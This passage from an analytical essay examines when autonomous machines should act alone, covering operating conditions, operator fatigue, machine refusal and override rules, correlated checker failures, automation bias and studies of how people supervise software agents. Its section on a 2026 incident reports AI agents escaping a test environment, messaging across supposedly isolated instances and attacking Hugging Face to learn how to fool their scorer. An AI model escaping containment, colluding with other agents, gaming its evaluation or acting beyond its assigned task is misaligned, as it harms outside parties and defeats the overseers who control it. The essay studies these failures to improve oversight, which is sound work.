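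For a single flight, an expected-value calculation treats the two estimates alike. They differ over a hundred flights, because a badly wrong guess about gas is wrong on every flight. That ignorance is a reason for small trials and reversible actions, since each flight also provides information. The chance of gusts is not in itself a reason to prefer a person, who would face the same gusts.

Gaps in knowledge are hardest to handle when nobody knows what they are. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, point out that designers can't model a feature of the environment that they don't know about. They expect such surprises especially when people use a system outside the environment it was designed for, when the environment changes over time, or when the system itself changes the environment. For example, a drone's downdraught might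 blow smoke or loose roofing into its path.

Engineers try to limit ignorance by stating a system's operating conditions, which for cars include the type of road, the time of day and the weather. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement for less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about three million hours without an accident, or almost seven years for 100 cars that each drive twelve daylight hours a day. Even then, the evidence would cover only those conditions.

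The system also has to recognise when it has left those conditions. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should, but Leahy and colleagues note that the monitor can't determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous roads or stop altogether. The problem is worse if the description of the operating conditions is wrong. A drone may have permission to fly over "uninhabited ground" and use a map to identify it, but after a flood a whole village may have moved to a hill that the map shows as empty.

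In *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments*, Murphy calls disaster sites "deconstructed" because something has damaged or destroyed their structure, so prior knowledge of them is likely to be wrong. They are also irregular, change with daylight and fog, and push robots to the limits of their design. A robot with an old floor plan may plan a route across a floor that has collapsed, whereas without a plan it would have to look before moving.

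Autonomy is useful mainly in unpredictable environments, where designers can't foresee every situation and write a rule for each. But that unpredictability also makes their tests a poorer guide to what the system will do. The case for autonomy is strongest where the machine can observe the new facts for itself and correct its mistakes, as when a drone finds a fallen tree across its route and flies around it.

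### What the user means, and in what state

Some of the uncertainty comes from instructions that leave things out. The pilot who said "stay with him" probably didn't consider whether the drone should stay until its battery died. A designer can estimate this uncertainty by asking several pilots what the instruction permits, or by recording how often users undo what the system does. If seven pilots in ten would allow a low pass and three would forbid it, the drone should ask the pilot if it is in contact. If it isn't, it should prefer an action acceptable under either reading, such as circling at its current height for as long as its charge allows.

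Users also make mistakes, and they are likely to make more in an emergency. Murphy, in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, divides robot use into normal, novel and emergency. Use is novel if the robot, its mission, its surroundings, the people working with it or the place where they work has changed. It is an emergency if the responsible authority has declared the situation abnormal and time-critical. The daily work of a hospital emergency room therefore doesn't count as an emergency, though a hurricane does.

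Murphy explains the difference with a model of mental capacity. Operating a robot demands mental effort for the task itself, for interpreting what the robot's sensors show, and for working with other people. Errors become more likely as the total demand approaches the operator's capacity. Novelty raises the demand, while an emergency always reduces the capacity through lost sleep, physical discomfort and worry. In an invented example, an operator with a capacity of 100 can manage a job that demands 80, but the same job overloads the operator if exhaustion reduces that capacity to 70.

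Her team's flights at the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii in May 2018 illustrate this. The pilots were experienced, but they worked unpredictable hours, including a stretch of more than 24, and often wore respirators. One night they flew a routine mapping mission three times because the drone hadn't recorded its pictures correctly the first two times. The next day, a drone hovered when it should have climbed to its mapping height. The pilot eventually found that someone had left an altitude limit in the settings from an earlier flight in the continental United States.

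Murphy attributes both problems to fatigue, since nothing else had changed from the previous days. She presumes the first was a human error, though she can't rule out a software fault. Her other case, Hurricane Michael in October 2018, had a predictable schedule and easier working conditions, but two squads still sent drones into the same area at the same height. One squad noticed and moved its drone away. There are too few incidents to compare error rates, and her own team judged the causes. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (2025) cites earlier research for the similar claim that people's decisions become less accurate after long exposure to disaster work.

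If stress makes people less accurate, a machine can be less accurate too and still outperform them. If the coordinator in the gully example falls from 95% accuracy to 80% after a day without sleep, while the software stays at 85%, asking the coordinator no longer helps, even if the answer comes at once. Murphy asks why anyone would use autonomy only in extraordinary situations if it were good enough to replace a person. One answer is that it may be good enough to replace an exhausted person but not a rested one. Her practical objection is harder to dismiss. Operators may not trust a function they rarely use, and supervising it may overload them further, so she wants autonomous functions to be part of normal use.

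More autonomy wouldn't have prevented the altitude error, though. The mapping software was already flying the drone by itself, within a limit that a person had set wrongly. Automating the flight meant that people could make mistakes in the settings instead of at the controls.

### When may a machine refuse?

A system that detects a mistaken or malicious command could refuse to carry it out. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no experiments, discusses when a system should refuse and when a person should be able to overrule it. The paper proposes that a machine check in turn whether a command is feasible, safe, consistent with law and ethics, and efficient, and that it justify any refusal. A user would need the authority to force the machine to comply and would have to accept liability. Whether an override is possible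 at all would depend on the reason for the refusal.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task isn't feasible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient, for example because the machine has a more important task | In an emergency |

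The second and third rows are based on the idea that users can accept a risk to themselves, while bystanders have no chance to consent. Inefficiency and damage to the machine are lesser harms, which an emergency can outweigh.

In one of the paper's examples, a passenger orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital faster. The taxi refuses, and the passenger forces it to turn. The table permits this because a user may override any refusal based on illegality, so the emergency makes no difference. The table would also permit the override for another passenger in the paper, who wants the same turn and argues only that the street is empty and there are no police.

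The procedure is also slowest when speed matters most. To override a refusal based on damage to the machine, the user only has to show authority and accept liability, but Slavkovik and colleagues require a structured dialogue for a legal or ethical refusal. The passenger on the way to hospital would have to go through that dialogue with the taxi, while one who urgently needed it to drive across a field, wrecking its suspension, would not.

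The answer changes again if another car is coming, because the turn would then endanger other people and nobody could force the taxi to make it. That restriction seems right, but illegal driving is often illegal because it is dangerous, so the outcome depends on whether the taxi classifies the turn as dangerous or only illegal. If that classification is uncertain, the passenger could be unable to override a wrong refusal.

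The emergency condition does matter when the passenger wants to drive across the field, because it lets someone with a bleeding child make the taxi damage itself, but not someone late for lunch. Slavkovik and colleagues ask, but don't settle, who has the right to damage the taxi, since the passenger doesn't own it. They also give no test for whether an emergency is real. If money can repair the damage, the taxi could accept the passenger's word and leave the owner to dispute it afterwards.

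The proposal is weakest against malicious users. In another example, a user asks an assistant to write and send phishing emails, and it refuses on ethical grounds. Under the table's rules, the user can override this refusal too, because Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will. But the people who receive the emails can't consent any more than the oncoming driver can, and liability won't deter a criminal nobody can identify. Physical or financial harm to outsiders should arguably block an override.

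Refusing every suspicious command would also be a mistake. Suppose one command in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 95% of malicious commands and 2% of honest ones. Out of a million commands, it flags 950 malicious ones and 19,980 honest ones, so fewer than 5% of the flagged commands are malicious. Refusing them all makes sense only if obeying a malicious command does more than 21 times as much harm as refusing an honest one. That may be true of commands to open a floodgate, but probably not of most commands to send email. In intermediate cases, the system can ask for a reason or for a second person's consent. Suspicion about the user is therefore a reason to give the machine more freedom to decline or delay, but not more freedom to act.

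### Components that learned from data

A learned component adds uncertainty of its own, because its training data can't cover every situation it will be used in. Murphy gives an example from 2015, when floods swept away 21 people along the Blanco River in Texas. Volunteers with drones collected a large number of pictures that someone had to examine, but computer vision didn't work across different seasons and vegetation. Murphy contrasts pictures of the Blanco River in June with pictures of Camp Creek Lake in February.

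An ordinary test can miss this weakness if its data are too similar to the training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites work by Ding and colleagues on a model that searches code for security flaws. The model scored 68% on a common benchmark, using a measure that combines the share of flaws it found with the share of its reports that were correct. After the researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples, it scored about 3%. A buyer who saw only the higher score might have let the model approve code by itself.

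Even accurate components can give misleading confidence scores. A well-calibrated component is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Testers can check this by grouping its answers by reported confidence and counting how many in each group are correct. Suppose the right choice of gully gains 10 and a wrong one loses 100. If the software reports 95% confidence, the expected gain appears to be 4.5, but if it is right only 80% of the time in such cases, the expected result is a loss of 12. Calibration can fail along with accuracy when the scene changes, so testers can't rely on summer pictures to set a confidence threshold for winter.

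Some components also change their answers for trivial reasons. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give the simple example of a light that turns green when a reading exceeds 50% and red otherwise. The light flickers when the reading hovers around 50%. One remedy is to turn it green only above 55% and red only below 45%, leaving it unchanged in between. Language models are harder to stabilise. Ghanem cites tests by Ullah and colleagues on GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. Trivial renaming changed its judgement in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four.

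Testers can measure instability by making many small, harmless edits to an input and counting how often the output changes. A system can run the same test while it operates and consult a person when its answers disagree. The test would not catch a consistent error, because a component trained without pictures of snow may give the same wrong answer to every version of a snowy picture.

Each of these weaknesses reduces the case for letting a component act alone, but only in the conditions where it appears. Larwood and colleagues therefore want designers to find out whether performance declines gradually or suddenly near the limits of the operating conditions. A gradual decline leaves time to transfer control to a person, but if the decline is sudden, the machine needs a safety margin so that it gives up control before it reaches those limits.

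### The Hugging Face incident

A learned component may also pursue its goal by means that nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises. The agents got out of their test environment and attacked a company they had not been assigned to target, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an exercise that could not be solved as intended. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic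 scorer worked so they could fool it. Agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

The agents were also mistaken about the scorer. They could already produce the required answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents spent much of their effort trying to get round something that didn't exist.

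OpenAI reached a compatible conclusion about the cause. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first treated the attack mainly as a security problem and later attributed it to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI found the models behaved worst when they had a great deal of time to work on a task that might be impossible. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

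These accounts have limits. METR examined mostly a single week, and to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts it relied heavily on AI tools that it says are often unreliable. Hugging Face's investigators, working from evidence on their own systems, had thought the agents were after the benchmark's solutions. METR's explanation of the motive is probably better, because METR could read the agents' reasoning. The incident also involved a prototype with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, so it can't show how often a released model would do the same.

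The attack on Hugging Face shows why stating a level of autonomy isn't enough. Nobody had given the agents permission to attack, and a stricter instruction might have had little effect because they already recognised the attack as out of scope. They could do more than OpenAI believed, and limiting the actions available to them would have been a more dependable protection. People also failed to catch the problem in time. An internal team had seen models reaching the internet in late May, an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation, and OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until about a week after it happened.

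California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The complaint also alleges that during a September training run, OpenAI detected another escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these claims. If the claim about the September run is true, it supports giving the agents less autonomy and giving more to the mechanism that shuts them down.

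Testers can look for such behaviour by giving agents impossible tasks in a sealed environment and counting the unauthorised actions. Easy tasks would probably make the agents look safer than they are. As with rare accidents, a clean test can mislead. Even if 1,000 agents all stay within scope, 30 in a run of 10,000 might plausibly go beyond it. That calculation assumes the agents behave independently, which the July agents plainly didn't.

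### When the checker fails on the same cases

The three sources of uncertainty often get worse together. Larwood and colleagues describe an imaginary airport where software recommends the order in which aircraft should land. An aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, which takes the data to the edge of the operating conditions. The recommendation becomes hard to understand or keeps changing, just when the controller has the least time to study it. The controller may then ignore good advice or follow bad advice without understanding it, a form of overtrust. Larwood and colleagues based the example on a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it declared a fuel emergency.

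Rubble seen from above is unfamiliar to a rescue drone's pilot and unlike the intact buildings used to train the drone's software. Murphy estimates that unstructured environments effectively double an operator's mental workload. The pilot is therefore more likely to miss the software's mistakes in the scenes where they are most common.

Eckhardt and Lee, who studied programs written by separate teams, developed a model for this problem. In Ghanem's version, b is the probability that the system makes an error in a particular case, and t is the probability that the checker misses that error. Let E stand for the average over all the cases that the system meets in use. If the system and the checker are independent within each case, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

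$$P_{\text{esc}} = E[b]\,E[t] + \operatorname{Cov}(b,t)$$

The first term is the product of the two average rates. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the checker tends to do badly in the cases where the system does badly, and negative if it tends to do well in those cases.

Suppose 80% of scenes are familiar and 20% are not. The system errs in 5% of familiar scenes and 55% of unfamiliar ones, or 15% of scenes overall. The table compares three checkers that each miss 15% of errors planted at random across all scenes.

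| Checker | Misses in familiar scenes | Misses in unfamiliar scenes | Covariance | Scenes where an error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness as the system | 5% | 55% | 0.04 | 6.25% |
| Equally good everywhere | 15% | 15% | 0 | 2.25% |
| Strongest in unfamiliar scenes | 17.5% | 5% | −0.01 | 1.25% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 2.25% for every checker, but this is correct only for the one that is equally good everywhere. The checker that shares the system's weakness lets through almost three times as many errors as that one, and five times as many as the checker that is strongest in unfamiliar scenes, though its average miss rate doesn't show this.

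Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by comparing how often the checker misses the system's own errors with how often it misses errors that testers planted independently. In the example, the checker with the same weakness misses 42% of the system's errors and 15% of the planted ones, a ratio of about 2.8. A ratio of 1 would mean the failures were independent.

The ratio applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If a disaster makes 80% of scenes unfamiliar, errors get through in about 24% of scenes instead of 6.25%. But the ratio falls to 1.2, because both the system and the checker do badly in most scenes. An organisation that monitored only the ratio would conclude that its checking had improved.

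Knight and Leveson found such correlations when they tested 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem also cites research by Goel and colleagues suggesting that the errors of different AI models are becoming more correlated as the models improve. He claims that models built from the same material will fail together when they write, defend and test software, but this is still a hypothesis. A checker that works differently, such as a physical sensor or a mathematical proof, is more likely to catch what the system misses. A person may be such a checker too, but less so after seeing the machine's answer.

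*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) proposes a disaster-warning system that would measure its own uncertainty and act alone only if that uncertainty and the potential harm were both below set limits, and if enough of a "safety budget" remained. The budget includes limits on how often the system acts and how much it can affect, and a guarantee that people can reverse its actions. These limits hold even when the system's estimates are wrong. The uncertainty limit offers less protection, because a poorly calibrated system may assign low uncertainty to its predictions about a flood unlike any in its data.

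The limit on harm has a different flaw, which is that it measures the danger from the flood rather than the damage a mistaken warning could do. The proposal calculates potential harm by multiplying the number of people exposed by the severity of the hazard. The rule would therefore require a person to approve the warnings that people need most urgently. A better rule would compare the harm of a false warning with the harm of a late one.

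When the software and the person both become less accurate, it may not be enough to compare them only with each other. In the gully example, with an error costing 20, waiting costing 0.5 a minute and a ten-minute wait for an answer, acting at once was worth 5.5 and asking was worth 3.5. Suppose an unfamiliar scene lowers the accuracy of both the software and the coordinator by 20 percentage points, to 65% and 75%. Acting is then worth −0.5 and asking −2.5. Acting is still better than asking by 2, but staying put is better than either if it is worth 0. Walking to the fork while the coordinator studies the footage is worth 1.5, so it is still the best choice, as it was in the familiar scene.

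## Does human supervision make a system safer?

In the gully example, asking the coordinator improves the result only if the coordinator studies the footage and is willing to disagree with the software. People who argue for keeping a person in charge often assume that whoever is watching will do both, and so will catch the machine's errors.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why human supervision often fails to make a system safer. A designer of an industrial plant who regards operators as unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks that the designer can't work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

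Taking over from an automatic system requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching the system may be inexperienced again. Something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

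Finding the fault requires knowledge, which also fades without use. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

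Even an alert operator may not be able to judge what the machine is doing. If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster than a person and can consider more factors, no person can check each decision as it happens. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Suppose a pilot makes five flights a day with a drone that needs rescuing once in 100 flights. The pilot gets real practice about every 20 days. If the drone is improved so that it needs rescuing only once in 10,000 flights, that practice comes about once in five and a half years.

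The better drone can still be safer, even if the pilot saves it less often. If the pilot used to save the drone nine times out of ten and now saves it half the time, crashes still fall from one in 1,000 flights to one in 20,000. But a safety assessment based on the old rescue rate would predict one crash in 100,000 flights, a fifth of the actual rate.

### Losing track, taking over and giving in

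Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. People build it up while controlling a process by hand and tend to lose it when they only watch. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has to act without that preparation.

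Takeover time is how long a person needs to regain control safely. Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres per second when it detects a cliff 60 metres ahead that it can't plan a way around. It will reach the cliff in four seconds. If the pilot has been looking at another screen and needs ten seconds to understand the problem, the drone would have to alert the pilot 150 metres before the cliff. A better design would make the drone stop and hover before alerting the pilot.

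Automatic control can also hide a fault, leaving the human supervisor less time to respond. A drone with a failing motor might compensate by running its other motors harder, so the pilot sees steady flight until the drone can no longer compensate. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for such unusual adjustments and fail in obvious ways.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

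This bias can remove most of the benefit of asking. If the coordinator in the original gully example accepts the software's choice without checking in 70% of cases, the coordinator's accuracy falls from 95% to 88%, close to the software's 85%. The value of asking, before subtracting the loss from waiting, falls from 8.5 to 6.4. Acting at once is still worth 5.5, so asking is better only if each minute of waiting loses less than 0.09, down from 0.3. If the coordinator always accepts the software's choice, asking only adds delay.

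Operators' having too little trust in a machine also causes trouble. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and had the extra work of checking the computer. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual.

### Following a robot through smoke

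*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on overtrust in an emergency. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the design. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, without telling them the study's real purpose. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to complete a survey and read an article. In some cases, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice.

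While the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door to find the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had entered through had exit signs but was in another direction.

The main comparison involved 26 people. The robot had guided 13 of them efficiently and 13 by a roundabout route, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, slides by Wagner, one of the researchers. All 26 followed the robot in the emergency.

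The researchers then tested more obvious failures on the other 16 volunteers. For some, the robot stopped moving before the emergency and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. For others, it pointed during the emergency towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way, and some still followed its directions. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette reports that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it, and three left by the marked exit. Since all 26 people in the main comparison followed it, 11 of the other 16 must have too.

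Only 13 people had seen the robot perform badly, so even though all of them followed it, the true share who would refuse could plausibly be as high as 20%. Wagner's slides also report that volunteers gave the emergency low scores for realism and that few noticed the exit sign. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations from the researchers, including that volunteers were being polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

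Following the robot to the back exit may not have been a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway through which the volunteers had entered, so a different way out could have seemed sensible. Walking towards a blocked, dark room is much clearer evidence of overtrust, but the follow-up groups whose sizes Wagner gives had at most six people each.

An experiment by Booth and colleagues, which Wagner also describes, avoids part of this problem because its participants didn't know they were in an experiment. A robot asked students to let it through a secure door shortly after they had received a security warning. When the robot gave an excuse, 80% opened the door. In later interviews, 15 students said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

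Virtual evacuations have given quite different results. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited 106 online workers for one experiment and 129 for a second. Each person had to escape two virtual mazes, with a cash bonus for speed in one experiment and a time limit for survival in the other. Before each maze, they chose whether to use a robot guide. A good robot found the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit.

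Self-reported trust was 53% lower when the robot performed poorly, and people who reported less trust were much less likely to use it. But people had to recognise the failure first. In a pilot test, some followed a robot for more than 15 minutes as it searched everywhere except where the exit was.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports another virtual evacuation, this time with a crowd. In one version, a robot led the person all the way to an exit, and in the other, robots stood at junctions and pointed the way. The table gives the share of people who followed the robots' guidance.

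| What the person had seen | Robot leads the way | Robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake and no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake by the robot | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| An earlier mistake and a crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that a robot's mistake reduced people's trust in it, but not as much as seeing other people leave by a different route. It also reports that most people in a simulation followed the crowd. The researchers had already run nearly 70 people through a physical evacuation experiment, and planned to test what people do when a robot changes its directions midway.

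*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people may trust a faulty robot more when they feel real danger, partly because they can shift responsibility to it. This could explain why the physical and virtual results differed, but so could having a real robot present or having no crowd in the 2016 study. Because the realism scores were low, it is also unclear how much danger the volunteers felt. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that people under pressure sometimes follow a machine they have good reason to doubt.

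Someone fleeing a building can ignore the robot but can't correct it, so they aren't a supervisor. They are more like a coordinator who has a few seconds to accept or reject a recommendation. The 2016 researchers, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. Nobody can guarantee perfect performance, and a robot can indicate a malfunction only if it can detect it.

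### How people supervise software agents

Evidence from ordinary work is less dramatic but covers far more people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with its Claude models, some through Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to have every action approved automatically.

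Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users mostly rely on human approval, so they have little need to interrupt, and move towards human supervision as they gain experience. That seems plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting than average from the start.

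An interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error, either. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical information or corrections (32%). In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The agent also limited its own autonomy. It stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

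The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, compared with 25 minutes the previous autumn. Bainbridge thought people could watch attentively for only half an hour, so a user who intends to step in during such a long turn may not be watching when needed.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It judged 0.8% of them (about 8,000) to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of actions came from agents with some apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to recognise.

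Anthropic was studying its own product, so it had excellent data but also a commercial interest in the result. Claude itself classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying records. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. The researchers often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether a person reviewed it later. The data came from one company, and the evidence about experience came from a product that people use mainly for programming, where they can run the code to see if it works.

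Anthropic advises governments against requiring people to approve every action an AI agent takes, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. The company benefits if its agents can work with fewer interruptions. Its advice may still be right, but the study counted approvals and interruptions, not the harmful actions that people caught or missed.

### What supervisors need

Supervision works best when people have enough time, information that doesn't depend on the machine's judgement, regular practice and real power to stop the system.

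Whether a person can respond in time depends on how quickly a failure develops. Bainbridge would let a person work out what to do if the process can safely run for several minutes. If a failure takes only seconds, she requires a reliable automatic response, and if that isn't possible and the harm would be unacceptable, she says nobody should build the system. For failures between these extremes, a well-rehearsed response can gain time. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically.

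Information independent of the machine gives a person a reason to disagree with it. The search coordinator could choose a gully from the raw footage before seeing the software's choice. This takes longer than confirming a recommendation, so it makes most sense when an error would be serious. In industrial plants, Bainbridge favours wiring the most important displays directly to the instruments, so operators still have them if the computer fails.

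For practice, she suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't feasible. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should cover general problem-solving as well as specific responses. This is compatible with Murphy's advice to use autonomous functions in normal work, because drone pilots have to know both how the automatic search behaves and how to fly without it.

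A supervisor needs more than a button to stop a system safely and in time. At OpenAI, an alert in June 2026 failed to stop the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A supervisor who needs a manager's permission, or whose manager complains about every false alarm, may act too late. The system also needs a safe way to stop, since cutting a drone's motors in mid-air could be worse than letting it continue.

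People needn't do all the checking themselves, so Ghanem leaves them with the authority to decide what the system should do, accountability for the results, and the power to halt it as a last resort. This role is more realistic than checking every action, but the power to halt helps only if the supervisor learns of the problem in time.

### Asking less often and catching more

Approving every action divides a supervisor's attention into very small pieces. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, and a reviewer has 200 minutes to check them. That allows 12 seconds per action. Let the chance of recognising a harmful action after t seconds be

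$$1 - e^{-t/60}$$

so that a reviewer catches 18% of harmful actions in 12 seconds and 86% in two minutes. The table compares four ways to use the same 200 minutes.

| What the reviewer checks | Time for each | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 12 seconds | 20 | 3.6 |
| 100 actions at random | 2 minutes | 2 | 1.7 |
| 100 actions from a good filter | 2 minutes | 16 | 13.8 |
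| 100 actions from a poor filter | 2 minutes | 4 | 3.5 |

With a good filter, the reviewer catches almost four times as many harmful actions while checking a tenth as many actions overall. The reviewer's attention may also last longer, because about one in six of the actions checked is harmful instead of one in 50. But reducing the number of approvals doesn't help by itself, as the random sample shows. In this example, the filter has to find at least 21% of the harmful actions to do better than checking everything.

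An obvious filter is to send the reviewer only the irreversible actions. If these make up 0.8% of the total, as in Anthropic's sample, the reviewer would receive eight of the 1,000 and could spend 25 minutes on each. Reversible actions would still need some limit, as Friday's repeated postponements showed.

Companies have begun to use filters of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that, on several plans, a classifier replaces the approval prompts that were standard at the time of the February study. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue.

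Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that its own classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode. The company's figures show that a filter can greatly reduce interruptions, but the argument that it also catches more errors still depends mainly on reasoning like the example above.

The approval rate can't settle the question either. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93% of agents' permission requests. If 2% of requests are harmful, a user who rejects 7% might be catching every harmful one or none of them. Larwood and colleagues recommend monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. This could reveal someone who approves everything, but it wouldn't show how many errors a more selective reviewer misses.

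A better test is to plant harmful requests and count how many get through. Ghanem describes a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 security flaws that the organisers had planted. An organisation could test its supervisors similarly with harmless imitations of dangerous actions. It should plant them before the filter as well as after it, because a reviewer can't catch an action that the filter never passes on.

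## Why might an emergency justify more autonomy?

A supervisor needs time to think and a way to reach the machine, and a disaster may leave neither. Sorell, in *Emergencies and Politics*, describes emergencies as situations, often unforeseen, in which great harm threatens and someone has to act quickly and decisively to avert or limit it. Many people conclude that a machine should be freer to act alone in such a situation than on an ordinary day. Their argument has five steps:

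1. Harm grows the longer nobody acts.
2. The people who would normally decide are out of contact or overloaded, or would have to risk their lives to get close enough to judge.
3. So the baseline is bad. Without autonomy, the decision will come late or not at all.
4. The system, acting alone, would do better than that baseline.
5. So withholding autonomy costs lives.

Suppose a building has collapsed with people inside. A small tracked robot can crawl through the gaps, but the concrete blocks its radio signal after a few metres. The trapped people get weaker by the hour, and nobody outside can see what the robot sees. A firefighter who crawled in after it might die. Steps 1 to 3 are true here. Step 4 needs separate evidence, because a bad baseline lowers the standard the robot has to meet but doesn't show that the robot meets it.

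Suppose a trapped person has a 10% chance of surviring if nobody searches before morning, and drills suggest that sending the robot would raise it to 60%. Even if real rubble halves that to 30%, the robot triples the person's chance. But a crew with listening equipment might be able to arrive soon and give the person a 40% chance. The crew needs silence, so the robot can't search at the same time, and sending it becomes the worse choice. The baseline in step 3 therefore has to be the best that people could do without the robot.

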